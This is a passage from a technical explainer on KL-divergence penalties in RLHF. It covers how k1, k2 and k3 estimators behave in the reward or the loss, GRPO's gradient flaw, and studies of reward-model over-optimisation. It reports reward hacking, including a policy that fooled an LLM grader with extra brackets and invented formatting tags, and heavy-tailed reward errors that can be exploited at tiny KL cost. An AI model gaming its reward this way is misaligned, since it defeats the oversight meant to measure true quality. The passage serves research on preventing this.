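| k3 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Both k1 and k3 average 0.51 nats, the true value, and k3 has less than a third of the noise.

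The advantage of k3 over k1 shrinks as the distributions move apart. Schulman tested the estimates on two normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k3, so k1 would need about 200 times as many samples for the same accuracy. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were 2 and 1.7. Schulman was writing about measuring a divergence, for example to monitor a training run, and did not discuss what happens when a program differentiates the estimates.

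### Reward or loss

The KL estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. PPO treats each token's estimate as a constant, subtracts β times it from the reward, and uses the score-function estimator to compute the gradient. GRPO adds β times the k3 estimate to the loss and differentiates it by back-propagation.

In general, neither gives the whole gradient. Write k(y) for the estimate from response y. The product rule gives

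∇ Σ P(y) k(y) = E[ k(y) ∇ log P(y) ] + E[ ∇k(y) ]

The first term comes from the change in how often the policy samples each response, and the second from the change in the estimate for a given response. Putting the estimate in the reward computes only the first term, and putting it in the loss computes only the second.

To see the effect, let θ be the logit of the first token, with the other logit fixed at 0. At θ = 0 the policy is (0.5, 0.5), and ∇ log P is 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. The slope of the true KL divergence is

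0.25 × (−0.588 − 1.609) = −0.549

The slope is negative because raising θ moves the policy back towards the reference model's 0.9. Training subtracts β times this slope, so the penalty increases θ.

| Estimate and place | Slope if first token | Slope if second token | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.106 | −0.405 | −0.149 |
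| k3 in the loss | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

**k1 in the reward** gives the right answer because, as in the GPT-2 case, the missing term averages zero.

**k1 in the loss** keeps only that missing term, ∇ log P. This gradient doesn't depend on the reference model, so it doesn't pull the policy towards that model at any β. It only adds noise, equivalent to subtracting β from every token's advantage. If rewards are 0 or 1 and β is 1, no leave-one-out advantage can stay above zero after that subtraction, so the updates almost always make the sampled text less likely.

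**k3 in the loss** has the derivative (1 − w) ∇ log P. Multiplying by w turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's samples, so the result is the gradient of the forward KL, which is the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. For this pair, the forward KL is 0.37 nats, with a slope of −0.4. The program minimises the forward KL but reports the reverse KL, which is 0.51 nats.

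**k3 in the reward** gives the true slope minus the loss term, which is −0.549 + 0.4 = −0.149. In this example the slope has the right sign but is too weak. If the policy overshoots to (0.95, 0.05), the sign is wrong. The true slope is then 0.035, which would lower θ, but k3 in the reward gives −0.015, which raises it further. This happens because k3 is never negative, so it penalises tokens that the policy makes less likely than the reference does, as well as those it makes more likely. The second token, now at half its reference probability, gets a penalty of 0.31, while the first gets 0.001. Training therefore makes the second token even rarer, which raises its penalty further. With k1, the second token would get a bonus because its log-ratio is −0.69.

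k2 gives the right gradient when it is in the loss, although its value here is 44% too high. Its derivative is the log-ratio times ∇ log P, exactly the quantity that k1 produces in the reward. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive this result, as do Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. An accurate estimate of the divergence and an accurate estimate of its gradient are evidently different things.

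### What k3 in the loss asks for instead

The forward and reverse KL are almost the same when the policy is near the reference model, but they differ a great deal when it is further away. Liu and colleagues compare k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss, both of which multiply ∇ log P by a coefficient.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | Coefficient with k1 in the reward | Coefficient with k3 in the loss |
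| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Half | −0.69 | −1 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

With k3 in the loss, the push against a token that has become too likely never exceeds β, but the push toward a token that has become too rare grows without limit. The policy seldom samples such rare tokens, so a run can look stable until one of them produces a very large update.

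The best policy changes too. With the forward KL as the penalty, and treating each response as one choice, Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the three responses from the GPT-2 case, with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the reverse KL gave an optimum of 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15. The forward KL gives 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66, so the policy writes the highest-scoring response more than four times as often for the same β. At β = 0.1, both optima nearly always write the third response, but the forward KL leaves the first one a probability of 3%, whereas the reverse KL leaves it about 8 in a trillion.

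Forward KL thus gives a smaller penalty than reverse KL when the policy starts producing outputs that were rare under the reference model, and a larger one when it stops producing common outputs. In small experiments with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos confirmed that using k3 in the loss leads to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

### Long responses and old samples

When responses have more than one token, a penalty in the loss also usually ignores how an early token affects the divergence later on, because it compares the two models' next-token probabilities separately at each position. Suppose the policy and the reference model both choose A or B with equal probability as the first token, and the divergence over the rest of the response is 3 nats after A and zero after B. Writing A less often would reduce the total divergence, whose slope with respect to A's logit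 is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A token-level loss gives a slope of zero for that logit, because the two models agree at the first position. A penalty in the reward includes this effect, since the return for the first token counts later penalties.

Researchers disagree about whether the missing part of the gradient matters. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. The full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss, and using k3 in the loss reduced it little. Zhang and Ba argue for token-level penalties when a model reasons at length and the reward is reliable, because penalising a token for all later drift doesn't help in that case. On question answering with a search engine, they report an average accuracy of 10.6% for WARP, which penalises whole responses, and 31.2% for GRPO. WARP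 also averages model weights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Most published algorithms that put the penalty in the loss follow GRPO. Tang and Munos regard the problem as a bug and trace it to GRPO's published pseudocode, which later papers copied, and to the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO's developers chose k3 because Schulman's post had called it unbiased, which is true of its value but not of its gradient.

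Another error arises when the program takes several gradient steps on one batch, because the samples then come from an older policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's penalty lacks the importance weight that would correct this, which is PPO's ratio ρ of new to old probability. Suppose the policy sampled from (0.5, 0.5) and has since moved to (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergence from the reference model is now 0.31 nats, but an unweighted average of k3 over the old samples gives 0.37. Weighting the two tokens by 1.2 and 0.8 gives the correct 0.31. PPO doesn't need a separate correction, because its penalty is part of the advantage, which ρ already multiplies.

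The same weight also corrects the direction of the gradient, provided that back-propagation can differentiate it. At the first step ρ equals 1, so multiplying k3 by ρ leaves the value unchanged. But the derivative of ρ is ∇ log P, so the product rule adds the missing term. In the two-token example, the result is −0.4 − 0.149 = −0.549. Multiplying by ρ therefore turns GRPO's penalty into a token-level reverse KL penalty with the right gradient. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to 6 points higher than DAPO, a GRPO variant, on competition maths, but their method also changes the clipping, so the corrected penalty may not be the cause of the improvement.

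*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a different fix offered by the training library verl. It uses the straight-through trick to compute the penalty's value with k3 while back-propagating the gradient of k2.

For long responses, the total log-ratio can be extreme, and some programs clip it to between −τ and τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound on the sampling error in the objective that is proportional to 1 + 2βτ when rewards are between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, lowering τ from 50 to 10 reduces that factor from 11 to 3. But clipping also changes the objective, which introduces an error that more samples don't remove. In the two-token example, a τ of 1 cuts the second token's log-ratio from 1.61 to 1, so the estimated divergence converges to 0.21 nats instead of 0.51.

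Clipping also weakens the penalty where the policy has drifted most. In the Hugging Face run that ended 85 nats from its reference model, clipping at τ = 10 would have cut the penalty from 4.25 points to at most 0.5.

### The runs on Qwen and Llama

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of the four settings in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. To keep other factors fixed, they used leave-one-out baselines with five responses per problem and fresh samples for every update.

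| Setting | Expected gradient | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL of the whole response | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus the token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Chance probably played a part in that exception, since Llama was also unstable at 0.05. Qwen was more stable, and its stable runs performed much like runs with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. Liu and colleagues also found k1 in the loss nearly indistinguishable from no penalty, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a β of 0.5. In their runs, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did.

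Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and noise explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. The two-token arithmetic points to a more specific cause. When a token becomes too rare, its penalty grows, which makes it rarer still. A smaller β slows this loop but doesn't reverse it, which would fit a collapse at every β.

Both stable settings improved the models, but k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were 6.2% higher on two sets of maths problems and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the larger difference was in maths, at 15.9%, compared with 3.7% in science. These percentages are relative, so 19.1% higher could mean a score of 47.6% instead of 40%. The team measured the policies' entropy and forward KL but could not explain the differences.

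A further test supports the view that the gradient matters more than the estimator. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the product rule, so it gives the correct gradient with either k1 or k3. In runs with Qwen at β = 0.1, all three settings with a correct gradient outperformed k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward alone did best at maths, and k3 in both places did best at science.

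The comparison is weakened by using the same β throughout, because the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally under the two kinds of KL. Lower values of β gave better scores in both stable settings, so whichever setting restrained the policy less would have had an advantage for that reason alone. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the KL divergence reached. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained on MATH, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. Their runs stayed close to the reference model, where in theory the two should differ little.

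Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which one set of processors generates text while another updates the weights. This saves time, but the samples come from a policy several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with β at 0.005 and three levels of delay. With no penalty, training was unstable, and k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward didn't help. k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept it stable. Qwen2.5-7B on MATH behaved the same way, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss. None of the four settings has a correct gradient in asynchronous training. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response, which is very noisy for long responses.

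All these runs used verifiable rewards instead of human feedback. A program compared the final answer with the known one, so there was no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. With a reward model, the penalty also has to discourage text that the reward model scores too highly. Because k3 pushes only weakly against overused tokens, it could do more harm in that setting than it did in mathematics, but these experiments didn't test that.

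### The case for k3 in the loss

k3 in the loss does have something to recommend it. In the two-token example it gives −0.4 whichever token the policy draws, while the estimates from k1 in the reward vary between −0.29 and −0.81. Much of this advantage can disappear with a baseline. Subtracting the average KL of 0.51 from k1 makes both of its estimates −0.549, and Tang and Munos recommend a leave-one-out average for the purpose.

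Keeping the penalty out of the reward also helps with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so magnifies small differences. If the penalty were in the reward and all four responses to a problem were correct, their rewards would differ only because of the penalty, and the division would magnify those differences however small β was. Putting the penalty in the loss avoids this, though k2 in the loss would avoid it just as well.

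The best argument is that the forward KL may be worth minimising. Zhang and Ba compared the forward and reverse KL using an estimate that sums exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and samples one more to represent the rest. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and used a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference model. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 34.8% with k3, 36.4% with their estimate of the reverse KL and 42.3% with their estimate of the forward KL. The forward KL also kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training. When they added a term that encouraged variety, the reverse KL reached 42.5%, so the forward KL probably helped by keeping the policy from narrowing too early.

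## Gold and proxy rewards: how far the penalty protects against a flawed reward model

A policy trained on a learned reward for long enough tends to produce text that the reward model overrates. The reward model's score then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. To measure how well the KL penalty limits this, researchers need a second, more trustworthy judgement of the same responses.

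### The sweep of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues got that judgement from people. They trained a range of summarising policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying β, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the reference model improved. As policies moved further away, labellers liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

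One policy ended with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference model. Its summaries were long and strange, but they still gave the rough gist of each post. When a man posted that he wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of other posts were similar, and many included "pls halp". Since the summaries were about 48 tokens at most, 250 nats is more than 5 nats per token. The project's final summarisers ended much closer to the reference model.

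Some of the reward model's errors show up without any policy training. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and when the edit shortened a summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the edited version the higher score only 63% of the time.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Human judgements cost too much to map this decline in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels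 and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

They optimised with PPO, setting β to 0 in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The KL divergence of this procedure from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 10 nats even when n is 60,000.

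One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, even though a sponge is the usual answer to the riddle. The gold model is therefore the standard only by definition. The experiment measures how optimisation widens the gap between two reward models, but not any gap between the gold model and the labellers, or between what labellers choose and what they want.

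### The fitted curve

For PPO, the gold reward followed

gold reward = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The gold reward is the gain over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the runs, and neither is the penalty coefficient. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was d × (a − b × d), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. The PPO formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

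With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks when log d is a/b − 1, which is 1. At the peak, d is 2.72, the KL divergence is 7.4 nats and the gain is 1.36. The gain falls to zero when log d reaches a/b, which is 2, and the KL divergence is 54.6 nats. For any a and b, the KL divergence at zero gain is e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence at the peak.

| KL in nats | d | Gold reward with a = 1, b = 0.5 | Gold reward with a = 1, b = 0.4 |
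| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 148 | 12.18 | −3.05 | 0 |

The last column shows roughly the effect of a larger proxy. A single value of a fit the PPO runs across all proxy sizes, while b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Lowering b by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.1 and raises it by about a third, so a policy can move much further before the gold reward starts to fall.

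The two constants roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then half of any rise in the proxy score is real and half is noise. This noise lowers a by reducing the gain in gold reward, but it never makes the gold reward fall. The gold reward falls only if the proxy becomes less accurate as the policy moves. For example, a proxy might have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to this second kind of error.

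More data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less.

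### What changing β did

Gao and colleagues then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several values of β. The gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same for every β tested. A larger β only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. The penalty therefore affected the gold reward much like early stopping, which means ending an unpenalised run at a chosen divergence.

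The penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence. In terms of the GPT-2 case, it brought the policy closer to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL. But the gold reward at a given divergence did not increase, so the extra proxy reward came from the proxy's errors.

If this holds generally, β determines how far a policy moves along the gold-reward curve but can't raise the curve. The proxy score keeps rising on both sides of the peak, so to find it, someone has to judge samples by another standard, as OpenAI's labellers did for InstructGPT.

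The result comes from one policy size and one proxy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend on other settings. PPO's clipping slows the policy's drift from the reference model, so the policy was still somewhat restrained in the runs with β = 0. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

### How much the comparisons can support

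The 2022 curves describe the effect of data less neatly than the effect of proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for it. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose quality is independent and normally distributed. A policy k nats from the reference model can then gain at most √(2k) standard deviations, the same limit as in the GPT-2 case. The comparisons impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others, so the gain can't exceed

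√( 2 log(1 + 2pM) )

standard deviations, where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

If p is 0.01, 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.9 standard deviations, and 300,000 limit it to 4.2. The KL divergence worth using, at which the two limits are equal, rises from 4.1 to 8.7 nats, so collecting a hundred times as many comparisons about doubles it.

To test this, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish between them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the number of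 prompts rose with M, from 2 to 1,000, and some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

This adds a ceiling to the 2022 account but doesn't explain the fall in quality. The proof that the ceiling can be reached assumes a proxy that scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy never lowers average quality. The experiments also didn't include PPO. Their largest sample of 8,192 responses is only 8 nats from the reference model, and many trained policies go further.

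### Why a small divergence can hide a large change

All these results use KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved. Gao and colleagues caution against using it to compare methods, because PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. They also note that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, and that other changes increase the KL without affecting the reward.

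Suppose a group of responses has probability p under the reference model, and the policy raises it to q while keeping the relative probabilities inside and outside the group. The KL divergence is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The KL penalty depends on how much the policy's probabilities change, regardless of whether the change matters to a reader. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistaken claim 30% of the time. A policy that always agrees has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, from the starting model. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.024 points. If a response instead has 50 places where either of two words would do, each equally likely, a policy that always picks the first word has a divergence of 50 × ln 2, or 35 nats. Its penalty is 0.7 points, even though the meaning of the text is the same.

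The KL divergence is an average, so it can also stay small when a rare behaviour becomes much more common. Suppose the reference model writes some dangerous response once in a billion attempts and the policy writes it once in a thousand. The formula gives 0.013 nats. In a service with a million conversations a day, the reference model would write that response about once every three years, while the policy would write it a thousand times a day.

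### When errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that a policy can exploit such rare responses to collect almost unlimited reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often the error is extreme. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and a light tail otherwise.

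Take a heavy tail in which the reference model's chance of writing a response with a reward above t is 1/t². Responses with rewards above one million then have a total probability of one in a trillion. A policy that writes them 0.1% of the time, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence of

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.02 nats

The average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. The increase is about 2,000 if the policy keeps the relative probabilities within the group, because rewards in this tail average twice the threshold. Even at a β of 100, the penalty is only 2 points.

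Rarer responses can add even more reward per nat of KL divergence. If the policy writes responses with rewards above one billion once in a million attempts, the average reward also rises by at least 1,000, at a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats. The objective therefore has no maximum at any β, and the normalising sum Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite.

The quality of the text hardly changes. If true quality is normally distributed, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference model can raise average quality by at most √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2 standard deviations, so nearly all of the extra 1,000 points must be reward model error. Holding the KL at a target, as the adaptive controller does, doesn't prevent this, since a target of 6 or 10 nats is hundreds of times larger than 0.02.

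If the reward has an exponential tail, a policy cannot raise its average reward much while staying close to the reference model. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ under the reference model, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from that model can raise the average reward by at most 0.21. Raising it by 1,000 requires a divergence of 993 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for light tails. If error and quality are independent, both have tails thinner than exponential, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the best policy rises without limit as β falls towards zero. For example, if both are normal with a variance of 1, the best policy at a β of 0.5 has an average reward of 4, of which 2 is real quality, and at a β of 0.25 both numbers double. The theorem does not cover the exponential tail above. There, each extra nat of KL divergence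 eventually adds about one point of reward, so the objective again has no maximum when β is below 1.

The team then examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. A search for strings with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. The best string scored about 2.6 points above the Llama model's average, but that model would almost never write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points in average score.

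This is reassuring about the two models, although it tests rewards and the theorems concern errors. It also doesn't explain why the 2022 curves fall, because independent errors with thin tails should not produce a fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on mediocre responses. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with errors that happen to raise their scores, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started.

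Capping the reward, as Zheng and colleagues did with PPO in 2023, would rule out unlimited gains from a heavy tail. A cap is harmless if the extreme scores are errors, but it hides real differences if true outcomes are sometimes extreme, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of an agent that trades stocks.

### Fresh labels

The oldest remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, its gold reward is higher by b × d × log k than if it covers d in one round. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a policy that reaches 54.6 nats in one round has lost its entire gain by then, while one that gets there in two rounds gains 2.56. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

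Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy over four rounds, again with a gold reward model instead of people. Their policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and β was 0.0001, too small to restrain the policy much. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances in runs that restarted the policy from the supervised model each round. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained.

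Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round the proxy had four times as much data, so part of the gain came from having more labels. Newer comparisons also helped apart from the amount of data, because proxies trained only on the latest ones did much better than the first-round proxy.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most reliable choice. When the policy carried on from its previous weights, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. By then its output had little variety left, so it rarely wrote anything better for the new proxy to reward. The predicted gain from k rounds assumes that each round builds on the one before, which is the approach that failed in these experiments. Averaging the scores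 of the successive proxies gave no clear improvement over using the newest one, at least with the smaller proxies.

### Resetting the reference model

Another remedy, the reference reset, needs no new labels. At regular intervals during training, the program replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy, which returns the penalty to zero. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this on Reddit summaries, using a variant of GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summaries above the human-written ones.

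| Policy | Fixed reference model | Reference resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resetting the reference model should do no more than weaken the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β). If training reaches that policy and it becomes the new reference model, the next round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. If every round reaches its best policy, the total factor after i rounds is exp(i × r/β), the same as with a penalty of β/i towards the original reference model. In the three-response example from the GPT-2 case, one reset at β = 1 takes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15 to 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72, which is the optimum at β = 0.5.

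No lower β matched the resets for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. At the same KL divergence from the original model, the policy trained with resets had a higher gold reward. This differs from the 2022 finding that gold reward depended only on this divergence. Ackermann's comparison used fixed values of β, so it is stronger evidence against a lower constant penalty than against one that weakens gradually.

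Ackermann and colleagues think the path of training explains the difference. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the proxy then predicted more accurately which of two policy responses the gold model scored higher. Continuing to train for a while after the reward stopped rising was therefore important.

### Penalising the gradient

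If a small gradient goes with an accurate proxy, one can aim for a small gradient directly. Gradient regularisation drops the KL penalty and maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ is the strength of the new penalty. To estimate its effect on the weights, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and compares the two. On one set of maths problems this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating text.

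The argument for penalising the gradient is that true quality should change gradually between similar responses, so if the proxy gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. This penalty steers the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to its weights hardly alter the reward, and away from sharp peaks that depend on a quirk of the proxy. The proof assumes a policy that chooses real numbers, for which "nearly identical" has a clear meaning. For text, the meaning depends on how one measures similarity.

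The team tuned the strength of each remedy and compared them on general instructions, using Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the final policies. Each figure is the rate at which GPT-4.1 nano preferred a policy's response to a reference response.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
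| Supervised model only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All of these runs already used early stopping, based on win rates measured during training, and the KL penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points. So the penalty evidently did more here than act like early stopping, and more than it did in the 2022 experiments. The two results don't strictly conflict, because this table doesn't compare policies at equal KL divergence.

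Gradient regularisation helped most when the reward model was poor. Over three repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did better than reference resets with weaker reward models, but slightly worse with the most accurate one.

Another test used school maths problems, so true performance could be checked against known answers rather than another model's scores. The policy's reward for correctness came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the right answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. With no penalty, the real accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In runs with a smaller policy and no penalty, the grades rose while accuracy fell, and the policy learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

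Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region. A reward model that gives high scores to all long answers or all hedged ones has no sharp peak to avoid. A small gradient can also mean only that the policy's responses all earn the same reward. In their summarisation runs, they checked for this by perturbing the weights and by measuring the proxy's accuracy separately.

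### Other divergences

The heavy-tailed example suggests replacing the KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare responses. One candidate is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = sum over all responses of π(y)² / π_ref(y), minus 1

The ratio of probabilities enters directly instead of through its logarithm. Tang and colleagues prove that this quantity limits how much worse a reward model can become as the policy moves. If the reward model's typical error on its training distribution is e (the root of the mean squared error), its average error on the policy's responses is at most

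e × √(1 + χ²)

where χ² measures the policy's distance from that training distribution.

For the policy that writes one-in-a-trillion responses 0.1% of the time, the measures differ enormously.

| Measure of distance | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse KL, the usual penalty | 0.02 nats |
| Forward KL, with the two distributions swapped | 0.001 nats |
| χ² | 1,000,000 |

The bound then allows the error to grow a thousandfold, and the error can reach that limit. If a reward model is wrong by 1 point on exactly these responses and right about everything else, its average error is a millionth of a point in training and a thousandth on the policy's responses. The policy's shift toward these responses barely increases the reverse KL. The forward KL, which GRPO's usual k3 loss penalises in effect, is smaller still, so it protects even less against rare responses with huge rewards.

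A χ² penalty would make that trade not worthwhile, because the penalty would be about a million for a gain of one or two thousand points. It can't rule out every such trade, since a reward with tails heavier than 1/t² would still allow unlimited reward at a fixed χ². The penalty is also small when the policy favours something the reference model already wrote often. For example, if the reference model agreed with a user's mistaken claim 30% of the time, a policy that always agrees has a χ² of only 2.3.

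## Reasoning models trained with a small penalty or none

The KL penalty is partly a defence against the errors of a learned reward model. A verifiable reward has far fewer errors for a policy to exploit, so using the penalty with one needs another justification. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards to train its reasoning model on reasoning tasks because policies tended to exploit learned reward models in large-scale training, and because retraining those models took substantial computing power. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that a reward model's noise could dominate the gradient.

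### What β does to a right-or-wrong reward

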